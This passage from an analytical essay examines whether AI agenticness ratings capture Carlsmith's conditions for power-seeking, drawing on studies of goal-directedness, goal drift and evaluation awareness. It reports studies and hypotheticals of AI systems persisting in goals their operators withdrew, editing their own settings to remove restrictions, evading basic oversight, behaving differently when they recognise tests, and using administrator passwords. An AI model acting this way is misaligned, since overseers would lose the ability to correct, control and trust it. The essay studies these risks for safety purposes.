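Freelance work has proved even harder. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reports that by mid-2026 the best agents could complete fewer than 5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of paid jobs from freelance platforms. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

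A model with these failures can still have advanced capability, which requires the ability to do only some powerful tasks, but the failures make the ratings less useful for detecting it. An assessor who rated a model by how well it handles varied office projects might give it a middling score for goal complexity and adaptability. The assessor would not learn from that score that the model could find a flaw in a proposed security standard. The imaginary office manager has higher ratings but no advanced capability.

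### The model and the product around it

Advanced capability seems to depend mostly on the model. In the persuasion experiments, the AI only exchanged text messages with one person at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a chat service of this kind, ChatGPT-3.5, a 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. A company could offer a far more persuasive model in a product with the same two ratings. Those low ratings would be accurate, but readers could learn little from them about whether the model was more persuasive than a world-champion debater.

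A company can also build a very independent product on a weak model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025, choosing the stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into steep discounts, and proposed delivering products in person. An improved version later did much better at Anthropic, but it lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A scale based on permissions would rate this system highly. Shavit and colleagues' scales would not, because they depend on success. But even a system that ran the shop competently would be far from outperforming the best humans at business strategy.

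The strongest reason to doubt that capability is a property of the model is that the product can determine how much of it anyone sees. For the HAWK attack, Anthropic ran several copies of the model together and gave them mathematical software and published papers. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. A person typing questions into a chat window probably would not have gotten the same result. Shavit and colleagues likewise note that developers add tools to language models to raise their agenticness, and that web browsing, for example, helps adaptability.

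Even small product settings can affect how persuasive an AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of their AI that wrote about as much as a human debater and waited about 90 seconds before each reply. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. With them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness well, whether or not the claims were accurate. The limits would not have changed the AI's rating on any of the agenticness scales, because its goal, tools and freedom to act were the same.

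The model therefore sets a limit on what a product can do, and the tools, time and settings determine how close the product gets to that limit. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has advanced capability should test it with good tools and a generous budget, even if the product is a simple chat service. The evaluator may also need to persist, because a model that fails in its first runs can succeed later. In its first runs on AES, Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it that models give up on such problems too readily, and Claude rewrote its own supporting software to search for new ideas. Several days later, after a few more messages of encouragement, it found the central idea for the improved attack.

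## Underspecified tasks, goal-directedness and agentic planning

Of the rated dimensions, goal-directedness sounds the most like one of Carlsmith's properties. Chan and colleagues ask whether a system acts as if someone had built it for an objective, while Carlsmith asks whether we can predict its behavior as we would a human planner's. The two definitions differ in how many situations the predictions have to cover.

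### One job, three systems

Suppose the bank wants its payment page back online quickly after a crash. It could use a fixed workflow, in which a script restarts the server whenever the page stops responding. It could use a neural network that restarts the server out of learned habit, without predicting what will happen, because restarting after a crash earned it a reward in training. Or it could use a planner, which predicts the effects of several repairs and picks a restart because it expects that to work.

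After an ordinary crash, all three act the same way, as if someone had designed them to keep the page online. An assessor who had seen only ordinary crashes could therefore rate them all as highly goal-directed and miss the differences that appear when something changes.

| Situation | Fixed workflow | Learned habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash | Restarts the server | Restarts the server | Restarts the server |
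| The database has failed, so a restart won't help | Restarts the server | Probably restarts the server | Looks for another repair |
| The bank has taken the page down on purpose and says so | Restarts the server | Probably restarts the server | Leaves the page down, if its goal is to do what the bank wants |

Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions in a similar way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) describes habitual behaviour as automatic and fairly insensitive to the value of the goal, and goal-directed behaviour as dependent on expected outcomes. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing. If the rat keeps pressing the lever, it is acting from habit.

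The "as if" description therefore gives the same predictions as planning only in situations like the ones people have already observed, but the power-seeking argument needs predictions about new situations. Suppose the server rejects the system's password, and an administrator's password is in a nearby file. The planner has a reason to use it, because it would help get the page back online. The script would fail, and the network would do whatever had been rewarded after similar rejections in training.

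Habit and planning are sometimes hard to separate. Carlsmith points out that all complex thought consists of many simple steps, so finding simple rules inside a system doesn't show that it isn't planning. A network with enough flexible habits to respond like the planner in nearly every new situation would count as a planner by his standard, and the two definitions would give the same result. Lassiter and Bent note that a purely reactive agent, which follows fixed rules and has no internal picture of its environment, can handle only situations its designers anticipated. A high rating for adaptability is therefore probably better evidence of planning than a high rating for goal-directedness.

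A system can also plan without being very goal-directed in Chan and colleagues' sense. An assistant that plans a funeral and then a children's party may have no particular quantifiable objective.

### Leaving the means open

Underspecification matters to the power-seeking argument because a system that isn't told how to do a task has to get its method from another source. Chan and colleagues compare this to the delegation problems studied in principal-agent theory in economics, where one person gives another a job without saying how to do it, and the person doing the job may have different incentives and information.

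Let $G$ be the set of plans that would achieve a goal, $S$ the set that the instructions allow, and $W$ the set that involve gaining power. A system can follow its instructions and achieve the goal by gaining power only if

$$G \cap S \cap W \neq \varnothing.$$

Removing an instruction can add plans to $S$ but can't take any away. If a programmer tells the bank's coding agent to speed up the payment page by adding an index to one database table, $S$ contains little more than that plan. If the programmer only says that the page must load in under a second, $S$ also contains plans to shrink the images or to use an administrator's password to move the page to a faster server that belongs to another team.

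An underspecified task leaves the method open, so a system that searches widely for ways to reach its goal might find one that involves gaining power. But succeeding at such a task doesn't prove that the system searched, because its developers may have supplied the method or it may have learned the method in training. A travel site can find the cheapest flight without instructions from the customer because a programmer told it to sort flights by price. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of repairs to slow web pages can reproduce the usual one without considering others.

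A system may search without planning. A coding agent could try one change after another until the tests pass, without predicting what each change will do. It might stumble on the administrator's password this way and find that it works. That could be just as damaging for the bank, but Carlsmith's argument gives no reason to expect it, because the system did not recognise beforehand that the password would be useful.

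Success is better evidence of planning when the task is unfamiliar and the obvious method fails. It is stronger evidence still when mistakes have serious consequences, because the agent then can't rely on trial and error. For example, an assessor could ask the agent to speed up a slow web page where the obvious fix, adding a database index, won't work, and allow it only one attempt.

### Turning "as if" into a number

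MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In their example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. MEG measures how much assuming that the mouse wants cheese helps predict which way it goes.

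The first step is to describe how a cheese-seeking mouse with any given level of skill would behave. Let $U$ be the value of the outcome, $s$ the situation and $d$ the action. The model mouse chooses each action with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the mouse moves at random. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it picks the better action. "Maximum entropy" means that the formula assumes nothing else about the mouse.

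The next step is to find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse, whose behaviour is $\pi$, and to compare its predictions with random guesses among the $n$ available actions. For a single decision,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The best model of this mouse predicts that it will go towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability that the model assigns to the mouse's actions is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. For a coin toss, it is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because its behaviour would be equally predictable.

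A thermostat that always switched the heating on and off correctly would also score 0.69 for each decision. MEG is therefore a precise version of the "as if" definition and can't distinguish a habit from a plan if both produce the same actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the situations that actually arise. They suggest that researchers might identify a system's real goals by changing its circumstances or working out what algorithm a network has learned.

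The score also depends on the choice of outcome. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those responses, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. Success at an easy task is also weak evidence of goal-directedness. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, agents' scores for reaching it fell, although the agents still acted optimally, because more ways of moving around would have got them there.

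One of their theorems bears directly on power. If an agent's actions can affect a target $T$ only through some intermediate thing $S$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T \leq \mathrm{MEG}_S.$$

When an agent can reach an end only through a particular means, it will look at least as directed towards the means as towards the end. If the coding agent could affect the bank's systems only by obtaining a certain password, its behaviour might not show whether it wanted the password for its own sake.

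MEG is hard to calculate for large systems, and the experiments used only small grid worlds. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It depends on whether a system's behaviour is close to optimal for many simple goals, each of which rewards only a few outcomes. Like MEG, this measure is based on behaviour and was tested in toy environments.

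### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt and colleagues measure something different, which is how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. Let $R$ be the model's average result on a task, $R_0$ the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Its goal-directedness is

$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

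In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are inaccurate. To estimate $R_c$, the researchers separately test how well the model can work out a block's height when that is its only task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, a model with this measuring skill should average 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 17 cm. Its score is then $(17 - 15)/(18 - 15) = 2/3$. A model that is bad at measuring would still score 1 if it made full use of the skill it had.

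The researchers gave this task and three others to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each number of blocks from three to five. Most models did not use their abilities fully. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

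These scores measure more than capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower to someone else's design, but did no better than the other models when they also had to design it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable property of a model. But all of these models are now old, and a low score may mean that a model was pursuing a different goal, such as giving the short answers its developers had rewarded.

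A high score doesn't prove that a model plans, either. A model that measured every block ten times out of habit would score well. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, and Everitt and colleagues admit that counting measurements can't distinguish this from deliberate effort.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (*Push Your Agent*, 2026) found a similar gap in newer coding agents. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from code repositories. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. The second 50 items presumably require much the same skills as the first, so the extra difficulty lies in keeping an accurate count and not stopping early.

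### From writing a plan to following one

In one of the tower experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times. It then built a poor tower without taking more measurements. It had written a sensible plan, and the tests suggested that it could carry out such a plan, but it didn't act on what it had written.

An assessor can easily see whether a model writes plans. Testing whether it can plan takes more work, since the assessor has to give it problems that need planning. Carlsmith's argument depends on planning actually producing the model's actions, which is harder still to establish because the same action could have come from a habit.

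In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had it move through mazes to a goal, with the whole maze visible. The model chose the best move 97% of the time in 7×7 mazes and 79% of the time in 15×15 mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

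Some mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, habit can lead a model to acquire something that is often useful, even when its current goal gives it no reason to.

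The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. One probe recovered a blurry map of the maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on this map, so many of the model's errors may have come from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves before the model had made any of them. It got the first move right 66% of the time when applied after the model had reasoned about the problem, and 42% of the time when applied before. When applied before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in about 7% of cases. Random guessing would do so in only 0.1% of cases, but this comparison favors the probe because routes through a maze often continue in a straight line.

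The probes therefore found some information about future moves, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The model's moves did not change when the researchers altered its activity in a single layer, only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the maps and plans they decoded cause the model's behaviour.

### Staying on course

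Even a system that plans may not keep to its plan. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment portfolio. Each model had a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news stories that favoured the opposite goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

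With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only one nearly eliminated the drift. In a harder version, the models were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the models failed, they were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

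When the researchers filled the gap with one long meaningless message, the models drifted little, so length alone was probably not the cause. Replacing the models' own earlier replies with nonsense produced much more drift. This suggests that the models were partly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

If that is right, a long and consistent run is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. A model that makes a good choice at the first step can stay on course for the next 29 steps by repeating that choice. The test is more informative when the model has to change what it is doing.

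Newer models resist pressure much better, but they can pick up drift from others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the experiments. In the longest version, most models correctly identified their current goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares. Something similar could happen at the bank if a good coding agent took over a job that a cheaper one had half finished.

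Menon and colleagues also changed models' instructions partway through, from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profit. Their behaviour was coherent, but they were pursuing a goal their operator had withdrawn. Menon and colleagues note that models which resist drift could also be harder to correct and better at sustained deception.

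### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random accidents. They run a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which is not. They define error-incoherence as

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

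A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. One whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question, so question difficulty does not fully explain the rise. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may often resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

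This is some evidence against the view that AI is a relentless planner, but it doesn't test coherent execution directly. The researchers compared separate runs, whereas Carlsmith's condition concerns whether a system sticks to its plan within one run. A model could choose a different bad plan each time and still carry each one out faithfully. Consistent errors don't necessarily indicate a goal either, because a model may have learned a false fact.

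The measure is also a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.67, even though both kinds of error fell. Developers can reduce variance by combining several attempts, and Hägele and colleagues found that this lowered error-incoherence.

### What a long-term planning score supports

If a system is rated highly for long-term planning because it reliably finishes long, interdependent jobs, the rating is fairly good evidence that it can execute a plan coherently, because a system that kept abandoning its plans would fail most of those jobs. The rating is much weaker evidence if it reflects only what the designers intended, which Chan and colleagues' definition allows.

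Long jobs are demanding because a system can go off course at any step. In a simple model where the steps are independent and the system stays on course at each one with probability $p$, it stays on course for all $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, this is 97% for three steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) likewise reports that agents' performance falls sharply as tasks require more steps.

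Real failures are less regular than this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes results from Vending-Bench, in which AI agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. An average score would hide these breakdowns, which showed no clear connection with the model's context window filling up.

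*MerchantBench* (2026) compares AI agents with people at running a simulated online shop, and finds that some agents intervene less and less and fail to follow up on their earlier decisions. Agents' scores on the benchmark's measure of continued activity ranged from 11% to 99% with one set of supporting software and from 18% to 66% with another. A long-term planning score therefore measures the model and its supporting software together, and a company could change the score by replacing that software.

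The score also comes from jobs that people assigned, in which the agent has its instructions in front of it and the software may keep a list of what remains to be done. Such reminders seem to matter, since an emphatic statement of the goal nearly eliminated drift in the trading experiments. An agent secretly trying to gain power would have to remember its aim without reminders, or leave notes that somebody might read, while its instructions directed it to do something else. A high score may therefore overstate how well the agent could carry out a hidden plan.

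A low score doesn't rule out power-seeking, because some attempts to gain power take only a few steps. An agent that loses track of a 1,000-step project could still copy a password or grant itself an extra permission, either of which may take a single command.

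## Strategic awareness, which the ratings do not measure

Of Carlsmith's three properties, only strategic awareness has no counterpart among the rated dimensions. Goal complexity roughly corresponds to advanced capability, and goal-directedness to agentic planning. Without strategic awareness, an agent may be able to copy a password with one command, but it has no strategic reason to do so because it can't work out what the password would be useful for.

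### The nearest candidates

The table lists the part of each framework that comes closest to strategic awareness, and what a system needs for a high rating there.

| Framework | Nearest dimension | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Environmental complexity | Success in settings that cross several fields, involve several parties, last a long time or call for several tools |
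| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning | Decisions that depend on one another, or predictions far ahead |
| Casper and colleagues | Long-term planning | Reasoning about a problem, making a plan and carrying it out step by step |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality | Success in many kinds of mental work |
| Lassiter and Bent | Foresight, in the test by Chiappetta and Mahari | Reliable forecasts of what several alternatives would lead to |
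| Feng and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | None | |

A system that understands power well might do well on any of these ratings, but it could also do well without that understanding. For example, forecasts about delivery times can count towards foresight.

Two of the frameworks briefly mention something related. Shavit and colleagues note that developers have language models reason in writing before they answer, which helps with "strategic reasoning", but they seem to mean reasoning about how to do the task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention an agent's world model only as something that can raise its goal complexity. They explain that an agent that can look things up can update its world model instead of relying on what it learned in training. They have no scale for what the world model contains.

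### Many settings without a model of power

Environmental complexity is the strongest candidate for a measure of strategic awareness, because a system that deals with several parties has to know something about what people want. But the designers of Shavit and colleagues' board-game program could keep raising its rating by adding a thousand more games, none of which would include the computer the program runs on or the person who can switch it off.

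An AI can play a game with more human contact and still lack strategic awareness. Chan and colleagues describe Cicero, the first AI to reach human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which several players negotiate in ordinary language, make alliances and break them. Cicero combined a language model with a planning algorithm. Players of Diplomacy try to gain power over each other, so the planner did represent a kind of power, but only over armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Cicero could not have used that planner to work out how a second data centre would benefit it.

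A system can control a source of real power without representing it as one. Chan and colleagues mention that Google has used reinforcement learning to run the cooling in its data centres. Such a system affects how much computing its owner can do, but it needs to model only temperatures, pumps and fans. They also discuss recommendation systems that optimise a long-term measure such as engagement, and so have an incentive to change what users like. A recommendation system could gain considerable influence over millions of people while modelling only clicks and viewing times. That might do serious harm, but not of the kind that Carlsmith's argument predicts.

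A system could also rate low for environmental complexity and still have much of the strategic awareness that power-seeking arguments require. For example, a program's only job might be to plan how much computing power each of an AI company's models gets and when to retire old ones. It would rate low because it works in a single setting for a single employer. But its planning model would have to represent how computing power and shutdown affect an AI system's prospects, which is a large part of what Carlsmith has in mind.

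Environmental complexity is still some evidence of strategic awareness. The imaginary AI office manager could hardly do its job without knowing who controls the budget and that the owner can cancel its contract. At the top of the scale, where systems work in real organisations, the two properties probably occur together most of the time. The rating is least informative about strategic awareness in the middle of the scale, where a high score can come from a wide range of games or a large collection of tools.

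### Having power and representing it

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do suggest a way to measure something like power. In a footnote on efficacy, they propose using "empowerment", which is an agent's capacity to influence what it will later sense through its own actions. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S$ is what it senses afterwards, the standard definition is

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S),$$

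where $I$ is the amount of information that the action carries about the later observation, and the agent's choice of actions, $p(a)$, is the one that makes this as large as possible. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is just $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose the bank's coding agent can only post a comment or stay silent. It has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If an administrator's password lets it put the system into any of 1,024 distinguishable states, it has 10 bits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a version that runs from 0 to 1, and count anything below about a third as constrained impact and anything from about two thirds as comprehensive.

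Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it knows this. If somebody leaves a password in a folder that the agent can open, the agent's empowerment rises, even if it never opens the folder and wouldn't recognise the password. A strategically aware agent may have very little empowerment but an accurate idea of how to get more.

### Two questions and a second condition

Most current chatbots could sensibly answer Carlsmith's two test questions, about having more computing power and about resisting being switched off. But interviewing a system can't establish his second condition, that it uses the same knowledge to make its plans. A system might explain the knowledge without acting on it, just as a doctor can explain what smoking does to the lungs and still smoke.

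Under the definition, a system counts as strategically aware if it does something close enough to using a world model that the difference doesn't affect predictions of its behaviour. The same standard applies to agentic planning. An assessor therefore doesn't need to find the model inside the network, and could test for strategic awareness by changing whether a resource would be useful and checking whether the system's behaviour changes too.

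For example, the assessor could give the bank's coding agent a slow job and a form for requesting a larger machine. In one version of the task, the job is slow because the machine is too small. In the other, it is slow because it has to wait for another company's server, so a larger machine wouldn't help. A simple score would be

$$\Delta = P(\text{request} \mid \text{it would help}) - P(\text{request} \mid \text{it would not}).$$

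An agent that always fills in the form scores 0, as does one that never fills it in. The maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues had this structure, although they designed it for another purpose. Comparing the runs with and without a locked door gives $\Delta = 1.00 - 0.17 = 0.83$ for picking up the key. The model's behaviour clearly depended on whether the key was useful, though it might only have learned that keys go with locked doors. Ruling that out would require a test with an unfamiliar resource. The key also gives no power over anything outside the maze.

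The question about shutdown also has a harmless version. The assessor could put a notice that the server will restart at six o'clock among the files the agent has to read. An agent whose plans take account of shutdown would save its work before then, while one that could only write about shutdown might carry on and lose it. Passing either test would show only a modest form of strategic awareness, since neither involves power over people.

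### Situational awareness

Researchers have mostly tested a related property called situational awareness. In its simplest form, a model knows that it is an AI and something about its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists situational awareness under "Agency", beside goal-directedness and persuasion, but it is a checklist for safety engineers and doesn't rate systems.

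Situational awareness is about the system's current circumstances, whereas strategic awareness is about what would follow if it gained or kept power. A model might recognise a test from the style of the questions but have only a vague idea of what it could do with more computers. Conversely, a model that believed it was a human clerk could understand very well what money and authority bring, and plan accordingly, but it would go wrong as soon as its plans depended on whether someone could switch it off. Carlsmith's second question therefore requires some of both kinds of awareness.

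### Using details of the setting

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes eleven Google DeepMind challenges that measure whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular deployment and act on that reasoning to achieve a goal. Many require the model to realise that it can give itself abilities it doesn't start with. In one, a settings file severely limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, but its task requires a longer output. The agent can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its settings.

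Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges. Google ran 50 attempts and gave the model supporting software that made it reason and reflect before acting. The results were broadly similar to those of the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, but notably better on two challenges. The model also passed one of four companion tests of whether it could get around basic oversight.

The settings-file challenge is fairly close to a test of strategic awareness, since the agent has to see that removing a restriction would help and then remove it. But a model may fail because it did not understand its position, or because it understood but could not find the file. The results are also a year old, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

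Gemini 3 Pro failed most of the challenges, but in the transcripts it sometimes showed clear awareness that it was a language model in an artificial environment. In an easier version of the settings-file challenge, which Google left out of the results, the model wrote that this was probably a test of its ability to change its own constraints. So a model can recognise a test without being good at using the details of its surroundings.

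In another challenge, a calculator gave wrong answers. The model considered correcting them, but reasoned that in environments like this one, a strange tool is often there because a later check depends on its output. It leaned towards trusting the calculator. Its reasoning about what to do included a belief about its situation, based on how such tasks generally work, that the instructions had not given it. It is harder to establish whether the written reasoning determined the model's action.

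Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) calls this property situational awareness and defines it as a model's "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting". It sets a threshold for this ability combined with the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that the two abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff using the model, and may consider what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

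Google's evaluators aim to test a model with the kind of supporting software that people are likely to build around it. Unlike an agenticness rating, the result wouldn't be lower if the same model were sold as a plain chat service. Reaching the threshold still doesn't show that a model has strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, because a model could cleverly use the details of its deployment to finish a task without accurately understanding what lasting power would bring.

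### Recognising evaluations

Models now recognise tests often enough to complicate all of these measurements. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when researchers were testing it. In one exchange it told them, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In its technical report, Anthropic described the model's situational awareness as far greater than that of earlier models.

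The same issue came up a year later with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found awareness of evaluation in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at high effort. That figure may understate how often the model recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. It may also overstate how well the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. To measure that ability, a researcher also needs to know how often the model voices the same suspicion with real users.

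OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The same caution applies to any test of strategic awareness. A model that recognises the request form exercise as a test might leave the form blank because it guesses the assessor would prefer that.

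There is some evidence that recognising their circumstances changes what models do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they correctly recognised a simulated scenario as an evaluation, but that recognition sometimes led them to misbehave. If recognition caused these changes, then at least one fact about the models' circumstances affected their decisions. That makes it more plausible that other facts do too, such as what an administrator's password allows. But facts about power are relevant less often. The fact that a scenario is a test is relevant to almost every choice a model makes in it, and models have probably had many chances in training to learn how to respond to that fact.

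### Why training on text brings the knowledge

A language model learns by predicting text, and it would be surprising if one could predict text about power well without representing what money or authority does. Chan and colleagues point out that language models have acquired several abilities this way that nobody deliberately built in, including arithmetic, learning from a handful of examples and imitating particular writers. Imitating a finance director preparing for a budget meeting, for example, presumably requires some knowledge of budgets.

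Carlsmith also expected commercial pressure to favour strategic awareness. He thought many of the tasks people want AI to do would require or benefit from it, and that building systems with it might be the most efficient way to get those tasks done. He also considered it possible that strategic awareness would arise as a by-product of general sophistication. But he noted that highly specialised systems may need it less, and that tasks such as translating text or classifying proteins didn't seem to need it at all.

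A system with higher ratings for autonomy and efficacy can have less strategic awareness than one with lower ratings. A driverless car, for example, is rated higher than a plain chat service but probably lacks strategic awareness, while the chat service may well have it.

What a model learns from text can be wrong or incomplete, though. Carlsmith requires reasonable accuracy, and much of what people have written about AIs and shutdown is fiction. A model that had learned from novels that an AI can escape into the internet might badly misjudge what would happen if it tried. Training data also can't contain the details of a deployment that doesn't exist yet. The bank's coding agent may know that somebody approves computing budgets, but it has to find out from the bank's own files which manager in operations does so there. Strategic awareness therefore depends partly on what the model can access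 in its deployment. An administrator who gives the agent access to the staff directory and the minutes of budget meetings makes its understanding of who has power at the bank more accurate, and none of the rated dimensions is designed to record that change.

### Ordinary deployments

It is unknown whether agents use this knowledge when they plan everyday tasks. The evidence so far comes mainly from tests in which an agent succeeds by noticing a restriction or a resource. Experiments that stage a conflict between a model's goal and its operators are also designed to make power relevant. Power is not usually relevant to ordinary work at the bank. If a programmer asks the coding agent to correct a spelling mistake on the payment page, more computing power wouldn't help, and an agent with strategic awareness would behave just like one without it, so even thousands of uneventful sessions of this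 kind are very weak evidence either way.

Reading the agent's written reasoning would help only a little. People who write about slow programs usually say that a larger machine would be faster, so an agent may write this too and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also take this into account without writing it down.

The companies that run these agents could learn more by collecting sessions in which an agent had the option of asking for more memory, time or access. Engineers would judge whether the request would have helped, without seeing what the agent did. If agents ask far more often when it would help, including for resources that rarely come up in training, then knowledge of what those resources do is probably shaping their plans. The comparison would need care, because users tend to grant wide access for hard jobs, which are also the jobs where more resources help. Such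 a pattern would not be alarming in itself, since most users would want an agent to ask for a larger machine when the job needs one and not otherwise.

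## Independent execution, direct impact and the incentive to seek power

An agent that understands what it could do with an administrator's password will take it only if it also has an opportunity and a reason. The ratings for independent execution and directness of impact mostly describe the opportunity. Both depend heavily on who checks the agent's work and whether they check it before or after it takes effect.

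### Permission, reliability and motive

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so the coding agent's level rises as soon as the bank's administrator stops approving its actions and only observes them. We can't infer what the agent wants from its new level, just as we can't infer whether an employee wants to steal from a higher spending limit.

Independent execution, as Shavit and colleagues define it, also requires a system to achieve its goals reliably. An agent that can finish long jobs unaided could probably also finish an unauthorised one, so its attempts to seek power would be more likely to succeed. But the goals in the rating are normally the user's, so an agent that often abandoned its task to collect passwords would get a lower rating. A high rating is therefore slight evidence against frequent, clumsy power-seeking, but not against rare, careful power-seeking.

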